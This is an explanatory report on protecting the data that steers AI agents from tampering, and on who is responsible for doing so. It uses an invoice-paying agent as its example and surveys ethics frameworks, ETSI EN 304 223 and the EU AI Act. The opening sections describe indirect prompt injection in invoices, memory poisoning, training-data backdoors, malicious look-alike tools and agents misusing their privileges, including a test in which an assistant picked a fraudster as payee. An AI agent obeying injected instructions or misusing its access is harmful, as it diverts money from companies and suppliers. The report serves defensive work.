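# Protecting the data that guides AI agents from tampering: responsibilities and technical controls

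## What guides an AI agent and how it can be tampered with

An AI agent is a computer system, built on a large language model, that plans tasks and carries them out with tools, such as by searching files, sending emails or making payments. Its actions depend on material that other people and systems supply. This includes the data used to train the model, instructions from the company that runs the agent, and information the agent looks up or stores while it works. We call all of this material *steering data*. Anyone who can change an agent's steering data can change what the agent does without breaking into the software around it.

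### A purchasing agent and its steering data

A company might use an agent to pay supplier invoices. When an invoice arrives by email, the agent reads the supplier's name, the amount and the bank account. It looks the supplier up in the company's registry, compares the invoice with the purchase order, and checks any notes it kept from earlier dealings with that supplier. It then sends a payment order to the bank. To steal the money, a fraudster only needs to get a false account number through this process.

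*A2AS* (2025) describes a version of this fraud in which a legitimate-looking invoice contains a hidden instruction to replace the vendor's account number with the attacker's. It notes that employees cannot reliably check invoice details at scale. *GreyZone* (2026) tested a similar attack on a banking assistant by adding a note to a registered invoice, meant to divert the payment from the vendor to an ordinary account holder, "Alice". In one run, the assistant selected Alice as the payee, filled in a payment method, and then asked the user to confirm, as its system prompt required. At that point, only the user's answer could stop the payment.

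The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a paper by six cyber security agencies from five countries, divides an agent into a language model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. In the purchasing agent, those parts contain seven items of steering data.

| Steering data | Who can normally write to it | How long a change lasts | How soon the effect shows |
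|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The model's developer, and the company if it fine-tunes the model | Until someone replaces the model | On first use, or only when a trigger appears |
| Training and fine-tuning data | The developer's staff and contractors, and anyone whose web pages the developer collects | As long as models trained on it stay in use | After the next training run |
| System prompt | The company's own technical staff | Until the next edit | In the next session |
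| Tool descriptions | Whoever publishes the tool, often an outside vendor | Until the publisher or the company changes the text | When the agent next loads its tools |
| Supplier registry | Accounts staff with editing rights | Until someone corrects the entry | At the next payment to that supplier |
| Retrieved documents | Suppliers, and anyone who can send the company an email | One task, or as long as the document stays in a searchable store | As soon as the agent reads the document |
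| The agent's own notes | The agent, drawing on whatever it has read | Until someone deletes or overwrites the note | Usually in a later session |

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and fine-tuning is further training for a particular job. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that an application's developer places before everything else the model reads. Tool descriptions are short texts that the model uses to determine what each tool does and when to use it. They affect the agent's behaviour, even though they look like documentation. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, and that attackers publish malicious tools under names close to legitimate ones. Retrieved documents reach the model through a search step, which finds passages relevant to the task and adds them to the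 model's context, the text it can read at that moment.

The notes are unusual because outsiders have no permission to edit them but supply much of their content. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways an agent comes to write to long-term memory. It may follow an explicit instruction to remember something. Its system prompt may tell it to save whatever seems relevant. It may summarise a long interaction when the context fills up or the session ends. Or it may turn a task it has just finished into a reusable procedure. In all but the first case, the model decides what to keep, and typically nothing checks the text before it is stored. Dash and colleagues also find no robust mechanism in current systems for tracking where a stored entry came from.

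The delay in the last row of the table follows from the order of operations, which *MemoryDojo* (2026) sets out formally. Let $M_t$ be the memory after session $t$, $\tau_t$ the record of what happened in that session, and $x_t$ the user's request. After each session the system updates the memory:

$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$$

Before each session it retrieves whatever seems relevant to the request:

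$$c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t)$$

A forged invoice that the agent reads in session 5 can therefore enter $M_5$. It can influence the agent through memory from session 6 onward, but only if the retrieval step $\rho$ selects it. The attacker in this model controls what an external tool returns, but has no access to the system prompt, the user's requests or the memory software.

More people may also be able to edit the registry than it appears. If the agent has editing rights, anyone who can steer the agent can use those rights. The six agencies describe a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and then modifies contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert. The audit logs look legitimate because every action appears under the agent's identity. Security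 engineers call this a "confused deputy" problem, in which a trusted program misuses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

An agent can be misled even when the registry is correct. In one test case in *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), an agent must check a set of invoices for fraud using a vendor list and purchase orders. The attack leaves the user's request unchanged but adds a note saying that certain account mismatches are left over from a bank migration that someone has already reviewed. It also changes the agent's working instructions so that the agent routinely consults the note. The agent can then read the right account number, see that the invoice has a different one, and still close the case.

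### Integrity, authenticity, provenance and truth

Keeping the registry "correct" could mean several things. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its *data integrity* entry, defines *integrity* as meaning that nobody has altered the data without authorisation since it was created, transmitted or stored. A variant in the same entry also rules out accidental change and loss. *Authenticity*, in NIST's *authenticity* entry, means that the data came from its claimed source. *Provenance* is a record rather than a property. *PROV-Overview* (Groth and Moreau, 2013) defines it as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing a piece of data, which helps others assess its quality or trustworthiness. For steering data, the record should also cover what happened to the item afterwards. *Truth* means that the data matches the world,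 for example that the account really does belong to the supplier.

A record can easily have some of these properties and lack others. Suppose a supplier's finance director signs a letter announcing a new bank account but mistypes two digits. The letter is authentic and unaltered, and its provenance is complete, but the account number is wrong. The Society of American Archivists notes in its *authenticity* entry that authenticity alone does not imply reliable content. Now suppose a warehouse worker takes down the right account number over the phone and leaves the note unsigned in a shared folder. The note is true, but neither the agent nor anyone else has good grounds for relying on it. Finally, suppose a clerk with editing rights enters a wrong number in the registry, either by mistake or for a bribe. Integrity in NIST's sense is intact in both cases, because the log shows the clerk's name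 and the time, and the edit broke no access rule.

Some definitions of integrity are wider. The US National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (2025), which US, UK, Australian and New Zealand agencies issued in May, borrows a two-part definition from the American intelligence community. In general, integrity is the degree to which people can trust data because of its provenance, pedigree and lineage, and its "conformance with all business rules regarding its relationship with other data". For data in transit, it is the degree to which it can be verified that no person or non-person entity (such as a program) has changed the data unexpectedly.

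The clerk's entry shows what the wider definition adds. Suppose the company requires a record of a phone call to the supplier for every new account number, and this one has none. The entry still meets the narrow definition, because the clerk had permission to edit, but it fails the wider one because it breaks a rule about how one record must relate to another. The wider definition is closer to what the company cares about, but it comes in degrees and takes judgement to apply, while a computer can test directly for changes to a file. Here "integrity" means the narrow property, and trustworthiness and truth are treated as separate questions.

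In 1987, long before today's AI agents, David Clark and David Wilson proposed a model of integrity for business computing that tied data to the real world. *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* (Katzke and Ruthberg, 1989) records the model's rules. Someone must verify that trusted data is consistent with the real world. Programs must validate untrusted input or reject it. Duties must be separate. In the purchasing example given, one person submits the requisition, another issues the purchase order, another receives the goods and another authorises payment. An AI purchasing agent can combine several of those duties in one system, so a single false item of data may pass through all of them.

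### Hashes and digital signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a public formula produces from a file. Changing one digit of an account number in the file changes the fingerprint. A company can store the fingerprint of the approved registry and later compare it with one computed from the current file. The company has to keep the stored fingerprint where an attacker cannot replace it, since anyone can compute a new fingerprint for an altered file.

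A digital signature ties the file to a key holder. The person who approves the file uses a secret key to produce a check value from it, and anyone with the matching public key can verify which key approved the file and that the file has not changed since. According to NIST's *Integrity authentication* entry, the assurance starts when someone creates the signature, so a file can have a valid signature and still contain a number that was wrong before signing. The National Security Agency and its partners pass on the same caution about content credentials, which are cryptographically secured details of a file's origin and edits. These details help people judge authenticity but cannot by themselves establish that the content is true.

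Signing the payment order instead of the data still leaves the agent open to tampering. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses cryptographic mandates to authorise transactions. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) points out that these mandates protect the execution of a payment but not the reasoning behind it. An agent that follows a hidden instruction can therefore produce a valid transaction that its user never wanted.

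### Poisoning, injection, error and drift

When the purchasing agent pays the wrong account, the cause could be in any row of the table, and there may be no attacker.

*Data poisoning* means planting or altering data so that a model or agent that uses it behaves as the attacker wants. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems (2025) limits the term to cases where the attacker controls part of the training data. For instance, an attacker might add fine-tuning examples in which invoices with a certain phrase skip the registry check. The resulting model skips the check when the phrase appears but handles other invoices normally. Such behaviour, learned in training and activated by a trigger, is called a *backdoor*. Attackers who can change the model's weights directly do not need to alter the data, and NIST calls this kind of attack *model poisoning*. Retraining may not remove a backdoor, since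 researchers have found some that persisted after users fine-tuned a model for their own purposes or gave it additional safety training.

In *prompt injection*, the attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. The model itself is unchanged. The attack works because a language model takes in instructions and data through the same channel. NIST likens this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text that a program should treat as data runs as a database command. In the direct form the attacker is the user, while in the indirect form the attacker plants the text somewhere the agent will come across it. *SEAL* (2026) lists retrieved memories, tool descriptions and content from the agent's surroundings among the possible places. The indirect form is the greater worry for the purchasing agent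 because its users are the company's own staff.

*Memory poisoning* is data poisoning of what an agent stores and recalls in later sessions. The attacker has to get the agent to write to memory, control what it writes, and have it retrieve the entry later. This takes more work than prompt injection, but Dash and colleagues note that an injected instruction must be in the model's context each time it is to take effect, while memory poisoning needs only one successful write. David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia told O'Flaherty (2026), in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, that an agent may recall a planted fact weeks later, in a conversation that doesn't involve the attacker. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) similarly describes the attack as changing stored state that can influence tool use across future sessions, and the only tool call it directly hijacks is the one that writes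 to memory.

The terms "memory poisoning" and "prompt injection" are not always used consistently. MemoryTrap, a flaw that Cisco researchers found in the coding agent Claude Code, could turn a routine developer workflow into what OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) calls persistent prompt injection. Memory poisoning often involves an injected instruction that causes the agent to write to its memory, but it doesn't have to. An agent with a policy of saving useful facts about suppliers may well keep a sentence such as "this supplier moved to a new bank in March", and a filter that looks for commands would not catch it because it contains no instruction.

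*Honest error* includes mistyped digits, duplicate records and invoices filed under the wrong supplier. *Drift* is a gradual change in the inputs until they no longer resemble the data the model learned from. The National Security Agency and its partners give the example of a data field that switches from miles to kilometres. The purchasing agent might start misreading invoices after two suppliers merge and adopt a new layout. Attacks are often more abrupt than drift, but speed is only a clue to the cause. Intent can matter less than one might expect when choosing controls. A phone call to the supplier can catch both a typing error and a fraud, while a hash catches neither if someone entered the wrong number before the company approved the file.

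### Measuring whether a control works

*Attack success rate* is the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal, so it depends heavily on how testers define that goal. *GreyZone* counts an attack as successful if a new outgoing transaction appears in the victim's account. A run that ended at the confirmation request would count as a failure, even if the assistant had already picked the wrong payee. Dash and colleagues count an attack as successful if the planted content, or a paraphrase of it, ends up in the agent's memory, and they report an average rate of about 50% across two agents. The two kinds of rate are not comparable, because content planted in memory may not lead to a payment.

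The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless items that a detector wrongly flags. When attacks are rare, even a low rate can mean that most flagged items are harmless. Suppose the company receives 10,000 genuine invoices and 5 forged ones in a month, and its detector catches 4 of the forgeries with a false positive rate of 1%. Staff then have to check 104 flagged invoices, of which 100 are genuine. If they get used to approving flagged invoices without checking them properly, the detector will give the company little protection.

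*Utility* is how well the agent does its legitimate work, and testers can measure it with or without an attack under way. The other figures can mislead without it, because an agent that refuses to pay anyone has an attack success rate of zero. For the purchasing agent, utility without an attack could be the share of genuine invoices that it pays correctly and on time. Utility under attack could be the same share in a batch that contains a forgery, which shows whether the agent sets the forged invoice aside and pays the rest or stops work entirely.

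## What ethics-based frameworks say about who is responsible

An ethics-based framework for AI sets out how people should build and use AI systems, based on values such as avoiding harm and respecting people's rights. Governments, companies and international bodies have published many of these frameworks. *Ethical theories, governance models, and strategic frameworks for responsible AI adoption* (Madanchian and Taherdoost, 2025) reports that an earlier survey of 84 such documents found five main principles, which were transparency, fairness, avoidance of harm, responsibility and privacy. Data integrity is not one of the five, so a company has to work out from broader principles who should protect its purchasing agent's steering data.

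One case is enough to compare the frameworks. Suppose an email that seems to come from a supplier announces a new bank account. An AI purchasing agent with editing rights in the supplier registry updates the entry. The next genuine invoice still shows the old account number, but the agent treats the registry as more up to date and prepares a payment to the new account. A clerk sees the right supplier and amount and approves the payment, which goes to a fraudster. The finance director had approved the project, a project team had given the agent its editing rights, a vendor had supplied the agent, and security staff had tested it. Which of these people should have checked the altered entry?

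### From principles to data

Robustness is the ethical principle most directly linked to the registry. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by a group of experts, sets out seven requirements for AI systems. One is that systems should be resilient, secure and accurate, with a fallback plan, so that people can minimise and prevent unintentional harm. An agent that redirects payments on the basis of an email is not resilient, and this harms both the company and the unpaid supplier.

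The experts name data integrity under a different requirement, privacy and data governance, where they ask for governance mechanisms that take account of "the quality and integrity of the data" and ensure legitimate access to it. Privacy is a minor concern for account numbers that suppliers print on their invoices, but the rest of the requirement fits the case well. The new number was false, the person behind the change had no authority to make it, and the agent had editing rights that it may not have needed.

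The link between accountability and data is less direct. To answer for a payment, a person must be able to reconstruct it, which requires a record of the data the agent used. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI, calls on "AI actors", meaning everyone who plays an active role in an AI system's life cycle, to ensure the traceability of datasets, processes and decisions so that they can analyse the system's outputs and respond to inquiries. When governments revised the text in 2024, they moved traceability under the heading of accountability. They also added a line on "information integrity", but this concerns misinformation rather than the state of a company's records.

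In the purchasing case, a traceable entry would show that the new number came from an email and that nobody called the supplier. This would be very useful to an investigator, but it would prevent the payment only if someone had the job of reading the entry beforehand.

Under UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), responsibility should likewise always trace back to AI actors according to their role in the system's life cycle. The Recommendation also encourages organisations to consider appointing an independent AI ethics officer to oversee impact assessments, audits and monitoring. These three texts cover AI in general. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is specifically about agents and comes from a Singapore government body, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA).

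| Text | What bears on data integrity | Who should act | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, 2019 | Resilient and secure systems; data quality, integrity and access; audits of data | Mostly unnamed; developers and deployers can use the checklist | Expert guidelines with a voluntary self-assessment |
| OECD, 2019, revised 2024 | Robust and secure systems; traceable datasets; continuous risk management | AI actors, according to their roles | Not legally binding; a political commitment by governments |
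| UNESCO, 2021 | Safety and security; traceable responsibility; audits | Governments and AI actors | Not legally binding |
| IMDA, 2026 | Limits on access; testing; human approval of sensitive changes and payments | Organisations that deploy agents, with suggested duties for each team | Guidance |

None of these texts binds the company that runs the purchasing agent, though the OECD expects countries that adhere to its recommendation to do their best to implement it. The company can still have binding duties under its contracts or under laws such as the EU AI Act.

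The texts also differ in how specifically they identify the person responsible. Most of the European requirements have no human subject; for example, AI systems "need to be resilient and secure", and mechanisms "should be put in place". In July 2020, after a pilot phase, the expert group published a checklist for developers and deployers applying the requirements. A company could complete such a checklist carefully without deciding which employee should call the supplier.

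The OECD identifies who is responsible, but it defines the group very broadly. Its "AI actors" include the organisations and individuals that deploy or operate AI, so the finance director, the project team and the vendor probably all qualify, and perhaps the clerk too. Each should act according to their role, the context and their ability to act. This is sensible, but it assumes that somebody has already written down the roles.

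### Teams and approvals in Singapore's framework

Singapore announced its framework at Davos in January 2026. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by the country's digital ministry, MDDI, describes it as guidance for organisations on deploying agents responsibly. IMDA published a revised version in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework covers agents that an organisation builds or buys, and its starting point is that the deploying organisation and its people remain accountable for what their agents do. It also states that accountability becomes diffuse when several parties are involved in an agent, so it suggests how to divide the work within an organisation.

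| Group | Duties that IMDA suggests | What the group could have done in the purchasing case |
|---|---|---|
| Key decision makers | Define permitted uses, including limits on the agent's data access | Ruled that the agent may read bank details but not change them |
| Product teams | Design, test and monitor the agent | Withheld editing rights, or held each change for approval |
| Cybersecurity teams | Set baseline safeguards, model threats and stage attacks | Sent the agent a fake notice of a new account before launch |
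| Users | Use the agent responsibly, attend training and report problems | Asked why the account had changed, if the screen showed that it had |

The product team is most at fault. IMDA advises against giving agents write access to tables in sensitive databases unless they strictly need it, and a registry of bank accounts is surely a sensitive database. But IMDA's table of responsibilities doesn't give anyone the ongoing task of confirming that entries are true. The table is only an illustration, and a company would have to add that task itself.

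The company might also underestimate the danger because the supplier registry looks like a safe internal source. In discussing what makes an agent more likely to go wrong, IMDA contrasts an agent that can only use an internal knowledge base, maintained by trusted internal teams, with one that can read untrusted material on the web. In the purchasing case, the agent had copied an outsider's claim into the registry, and from then on the claim looked like internal data.

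Human approval is IMDA's main safeguard for consequential actions. Its examples of actions that may need approval include payments and edits to sensitive data, so the company has two chances to stop the fraud. The edit is a much better chance than the payment because the reviewer only has to check whether the supplier really has a new account, which can be done by phone. By the time of the payment, the clerk sees a familiar supplier and a plausible amount. IMDA recommends that approval requests be short and make the risk clear. For this clerk, the most useful information would have been that the account number had changed since the last payment.

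IMDA also suggests auditing the people who approve. A low rejection rate or very short response times may mean that they have become inattentive. These figures are hard to interpret when fraud is rare, because even a careful clerk will then approve nearly every payment. The company would learn more by adding a few test forgeries to the queue.

Two of IMDA's case studies make named people accountable. PwC Singapore uses agents to draft sections of internal reports and divides accountability among four parties. A use case owner answers for whether the use is appropriate. A technology risk team advises on controls, including controls on access rights and connected data sources. The development group builds and monitors the application, and subject specialists check the drafts for accuracy. If the purchasing company copied this arrangement, the clerk would have the specialists' job of catching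 false data at the end. The clerk's job would be harder, because a specialist may well recognise a false statement in a report, but nobody can tell that an account number belongs to the wrong person just by looking at it.

The other case is closer to supplier payments. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, runs its monthly payroll with an agent. Before each cycle, the human resources director issues a cryptographic authorisation that sets which employee records the agent may use, the contribution rates, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total transfer. The agent never sees bank account numbers, which stay inside secure hardware that blocks any action outside those limits. This makes it much harder for a hidden instruction to swap one number for another. But the director does not authorise the account numbers themselves, so a payment to a false account already on file could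 stay within every limit. The payroll process also checks account details against a second record, which helps if that record comes from a source the fraudster could not reach.

The vendor's share of responsibility depends largely on the contract. IMDA advises organisations to clarify obligations in the contract, particularly on security arrangements, performance guarantees and data protection, and to reconsider the deployment if gaps remain. The purchasing company would benefit from adding a clause on who may change the agent's tool descriptions and instructions, and how quickly the vendor must report a change.

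### Ethics boards, custodians and a global registry

Some organisations have created permanent bodies to apply their principles. In *What should an AI ethics governance framework look like?*, Reed describes IBM's four-part structure, drawing on a case study by the research firm Gartner. A policy advisory committee of senior leaders sets objectives for regulation and public policy, and strategies for privacy, data and ethics risks. An AI ethics board, co-chaired by the global AI ethics leader from IBM Research and the chief privacy and trust officer, defines and maintains the company's AI ethics policies. Each business unit has "focal points", representatives who are the first contact for ethical concerns. A volunteer-style network of employees promotes responsible practice.

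When an ethical issue comes up in a business unit, that unit's focal point starts an assessment of the project's intended use, the rules that apply to it, similar projects the board has already reviewed, and its fit with IBM's principles. Focal points handle low-risk cases themselves and send the others to the board with a formal risk assessment. IBM set up this system because review boards often cannot see how a business uses AI, while project leaders find general principles too abstract to apply.

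At the purchasing company, a focal point in the finance department would probably have sent the agent to the board because it moves money. The board could then have asked who confirms changes of bank account. This is an advantage over a published list of principles, because a particular person has to raise the matter with a body that can refuse approval. Once the board had approved the agent, however, nobody in the structure would have seen the altered entry. Reed reports faster reviews, wider coverage and better preparation for the board, but these benefits are weak evidence that projects caused less harm.

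Hospitals have a similar need for someone to look after the data itself. Grange, Ryuawa and colleagues (2025), in *AI Managing Agent-Based Healthcare Processes*, propose using "data contracts" to establish where data came from and making a data custodian responsible for its quality. Ethics review boards would oversee the AI applications in each area of care. The custodian is the closest match for the person missing from the purchasing case. A custodian for the accounts department's supplier registry would have been responsible for checking the new number or making sure that someone did. Grange and colleagues mention the role only briefly and do not specify what the custodian must check or may block. A European security standard, ETSI EN 304 223, defines a role with the same title more fully.

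A much more ambitious proposal would move oversight outside the company. In *Decentralized Governance of AI Agents*, Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues (2024) argue that central regulators concentrate power and can be a single point of failure. They propose ETHOS, a global registry of AI agents on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers share and whose past entries are very hard to change. Governments, developers, auditors, ethicists, civil society groups and users would vote on its rules. Experts' votes could count for more in their own fields.

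Each agent in ETHOS would have a digital identity and one of four risk levels. High-risk agents, such as those that manage finances, would face strict oversight, audits and continuous monitoring. Services called oracles would send performance logs and user feedback to the ledger. Independent validators would check these reports, for instance against other sources, and a majority would have to agree before a report counted. Validators would deposit digital tokens and lose some if they approved false data. Programs on the ledger would then compare the validated reports with set benchmarks, and could raise an agent's risk level, impose penalties or freeze its deployment. The ledger would also keep each decision's input data, reasoning and output, along with hashes.

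For the altered account entry, this approach would record the bad payment well but would not necessarily stop it. Validators could detect the fraud by comparing the entry with a source outside the company, but if they compared it with the company's own registry, the two would match. The supplier's complaint would reach the ledger as feedback only after the money had gone. Validators also have no obvious way to call every supplier whose bank details change, while the company already has someone who could make those calls.

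ETHOS is a conceptual design, presented as a research agenda. It offers more on compensation than on who should have made the decision. It includes special legal entities for AI agents and mandatory insurance, which would help determine who pays for the loss.

### Many hands and the responsibility gap

After the fraud, each person involved could reasonably say someone else was responsible. The clerk had trusted the agent's comparison. The security staff had no instructions to test changes to the registry. The vendor had let the customer choose the permissions, the project team had the finance director's approval, and the director had relied on the team for the details.

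Many officials contribute to a government's decisions, which makes it hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher of technology Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software, where teams, companies and existing components may all contribute to a failure.

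General principles can make the problem worse. If everyone is accountable according to their role, but nobody has written the roles down, everyone can believe that the check was someone else's job. Madanchian and Taherdoost describe a view in ethics that agency is distributed, so firms, customers, designers and developers share accountability. That may be morally fair, but it is a poor way to organise an accounts department, because each person can easily leave a shared task undone. Thompson wanted to judge individuals by what they had contributed and what they could have known. He rejected both automatic blame for the person at the top and collective blame for everyone. By his standard, the project team is most responsible, because it gave the agent the power to change bank details and could easily have foreseen a false notice.

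Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that there may be nobody to blame for what a machine does, unlike in the problem of many hands, where there are too many candidates. We normally hold people responsible for a machine because they can control it and predict what it will do. When a machine learns from experience, its makers and operators may no longer be able to do either, and then it may be unjust to blame any of them.

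Matthias's argument does not seem to apply to the altered entry. People at the company decided who could edit the registry, and they could easily have confirmed the number by a method accountants have long used. The argument has more force when the agent decides for itself what to save in its notes, or when a model contains a backdoor that ordinary testing would not reveal. Even then, someone chose to let the agent make payments based on material that nobody had checked. IMDA's position that deploying organisations stay accountable is compatible with Matthias's point about blame, since a company can owe the supplier its money even if no employee did anything wrong.

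Defenders of principles can reply that a principle covering hospitals, banks and schools cannot assign a task to an accounts manager, and that standards bodies and organisations are supposed to fill in the details. The OECD asks governments to promote technical standards for trustworthy AI, and the European checklist and IMDA's list of duties begin to supply those details.

This reply is right about how the work should be divided, but it depends on organisations doing their part, which they have been slow to do. According to figures Reed cites, 79% of executives consider AI ethics important to their company's approach, but fewer than 25% have put principles for governing it into practice. These figures concern AI ethics in general, and a company may have good payment controls without calling them ethics. Still, Madanchian and Taherdoost also find a gap between the ethical concepts in academic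 work and their use in industry.

A short rule for the purchasing agent could require the accounts manager to call the supplier, on a number already on file, before any new bank account becomes active. A deputy would make the call when the manager is away. The agent could propose a change to the registry but not make it. With this rule in place, there would be little doubt about who should have checked the altered entry.

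### What an ethics board can do about a technical control

An ethics board is well placed to decide whether an agent should perform a task at all. Dayos, a software company described in IMDA's framework, sorted its internal IT requests by asking how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles about 60% of requests by itself and needs an engineer's approval for another 30%. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security and permission changes. A board could ask the same questions about changes to suppliers' bank accounts. Mistakes there are costly and hard to undo, and the changes are probably rare enough for a person to review them all, so the agent should not make them.

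A board can also settle trade-offs between people's interests that engineers should not have to settle alone. A strict fraud detector may delay payment to small suppliers who need the money quickly, or flag foreign suppliers more often than domestic ones. Measuring how fast clerks approve payments may reveal inattention, but it also puts the clerks under surveillance. The company cannot use the attack success rate to determine how much harm to suppliers or surveillance of clerks it should accept.

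A board cannot make the control work itself. Its members meet only occasionally, while the registry may change at any hour, and few of them are likely to be able to judge a detector's design. If the board decides that the agent must not edit bank details, an engineer still has to remove the permission. IMDA similarly says that blocking a tool is more reliable than telling an agent not to use it. A board should therefore ask for evidence that the block exists, such as the result of a test in which someone tried and failed to make the agent change an account number.

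The board's approval can also go out of date. The project team may add a tool, switch to another model or widen the agent's access months after the review. IMDA recommends that organisations define in advance which changes call for a fresh review. For example, if the board approved an agent that could only read the supplier registry, it should review the agent again before anyone gives it editing rights.

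## Dividing the duties between developers, operators and data custodians

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (ETSI EN 304 223, 2025) defines a *data custodian*, the role missing from the purchasing case, as whoever controls permissions for, and the integrity of, the data an AI system uses. The standard divides most security duties between custodians, developers and system operators. ETSI, one of Europe's official standards bodies, adopted it in December 2025, and national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Companies follow it voluntarily unless a law or contract requires them to.

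### Who the developers, operators and custodians are

A *developer* creates or adapts an AI model or system. A *system operator* deploys or maintains one, either in its own infrastructure or for a client. A *data custodian* is responsible for all the data that a model or system needs to function, and for the policies on using that data.

In the purchasing example, the vendor that built the agent is its developer and the company is its operator. If the company writes its own system prompt, it probably counts as a developer too, because it is adapting the system. The accounts manager is the natural custodian of the supplier registry. The vendor also fits the definition of a custodian, because it controls the data it used for fine-tuning. ETSI allows a system to have several custodians and an organisation to hold several roles.

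### What the standard requires and what it only recommends

ETSI's documents use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. A company can therefore leave out everything in the right-hand column below and still conform to the standard.

| Control | Requirements ("shall") | Recommendations ("should") |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory and versions | Developers, operators and custodians keep a full inventory of their assets, and track, authenticate, secure and control versions of them | None |
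| Checks on data | All three groups check and sanitise data and inputs when designing the model, as far as their access allows, and again when revising it in response to feedback or continuous learning | None |
| Model components | Developers release cryptographic hashes for components that they make available to others | None |
| Public training data | Developers document where the data came from, how they obtained it and how the model uses it | The record includes at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time of collection |
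| Prompts | Developers keep an audit trail that covers the operation and management of models, datasets and prompts | Developers log changes to system prompts and other settings |
| Permissions | Developers and operators give the AI system only the access to other systems that it needs | None |
| Activity logs | Operators log system and user actions | Operators analyse the logs for anomalies, including signs of data poisoning |
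| Recovery | Operators adapt disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI; developers and operators create, test and maintain a recovery plan | Operators make sure that they can restore a known good state |

Some of the recommendations matter more than the requirements they accompany. ETSI requires records of public training data because developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. If a researcher reports that someone tampered with a web page for two days in May, a developer that kept the address and collection time of every page can find out whether its model learned from the altered version. A developer that recorded only a list of websites can't find this out, even though it may have met the requirement.

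The two provisions on prompts overlap and leave unclear how much the required audit trail must contain. A company might think it enough to document who manages the system prompt and how often they review it. But if someone deletes the prompt's instruction to check the registry, only a log of individual changes will show who did it and when.

The standard requires operators to keep activity logs but only recommends that they read them. It also requires the company to have a recovery plan, but not the ability to restore a known good state, so a plan to have clerks retype every account number from old paper invoices could conform. The purchasing company would do well to treat all the recommendations in the table as requirements, since most of them cost little compared with one misdirected payment.

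The rule on hashes is firm, but a company can apply it only when the developer delivers the model's weights as a file. The company can then compare hashes to confirm that it received the file the developer released. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the company has no file to check and must rely on the developer's word.

### Gaps in the standard

ETSI defines data poisoning as an attack that introduces malicious data into training datasets. A false account number in the supplier registry falls outside this definition, even though a custodian is responsible for the registry.

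This could affect what people check. ETSI recommends that threat modelling, in which staff work out how someone might attack a system, should cover data poisoning and two kinds of attack that reveal information about training data. A team that considered only those examples would study the vendor's training data and might never check the registry, the incoming emails or the agent's notes. The requirement to check and sanitise data is similarly limited because it applies when people design or revise the model, while the registry may change every day after that.

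Other parts of the standard do partly cover the registry. Developers and operators must design systems to withstand adversarial attacks and unexpected inputs, and a forged notice of a new bank account is arguably both. The introduction also lists indirect prompt injection among the risks. But a general duty is easy to overlook, and the standard would be more useful for agents if it named retrieved documents and stored memory. Later standards may name them. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy that focuses on attacks on agentic systems and is meant to inform other standards.

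The people responsible for monitoring may not know the data well. ETSI addresses its monitoring principle to developers and operators. At the purchasing company, IT staff who read the log would see that the agent had updated a supplier's record, which it had permission to do. The accounts manager might know that this supplier had used the same bank for twenty years. But as custodian, the manager has no duty under the standard to monitor anything and no right to see the log. The company could address this by sending the manager a daily list of changed bank details.

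Only three of the standard's thirteen principles list data custodians among those primarily responsible. One of these is the principle on securing the supply chain, but none of its provisions assigns custodians a duty.

When one firm holds several roles, people can also end up checking their own work. ETSI recommends that developers verify that the system includes the custodian's security controls. At a small company, one engineer might specify a control as custodian, build it as developer and approve it as operator, formally fulfilling all three roles without anyone else checking the work. The standard recommends independent testers for security testing but doesn't require them, and it has no general rule that different people must hold different roles. Clark and Wilson had such a rule in 1987. A company with too few staff to fill three roles can still follow the most important part of that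 rule by having one person change an item and another verify it.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act (2024) is binding law, but its main duties on data integrity apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk. Some of these are regulated products or their safety components. Others are stand-alone systems for sensitive uses. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. Paying suppliers is not on the Act's list, so the purchasing agent probably falls outside these duties. They still matter because they show what lawmakers expect of riskier systems, and because a change of use could make them binding on the company.

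The Act divides responsibility mainly between *providers* and *deployers*. Providers develop a system, or have one developed, and put it on the market or into service under their own name. Deployers use a system in their work. ETSI notes that its developers can be providers and its operators can be deployers. The Act has no equivalent of the data custodian.

Article 10 concerns the data that providers use to develop a system. Providers must manage the data's origin and preparation. Training, validation and testing datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete. If a provider develops a system without training a model, these rules cover only the testing data. Either way, they do not cover a supplier registry that the finished system reads.

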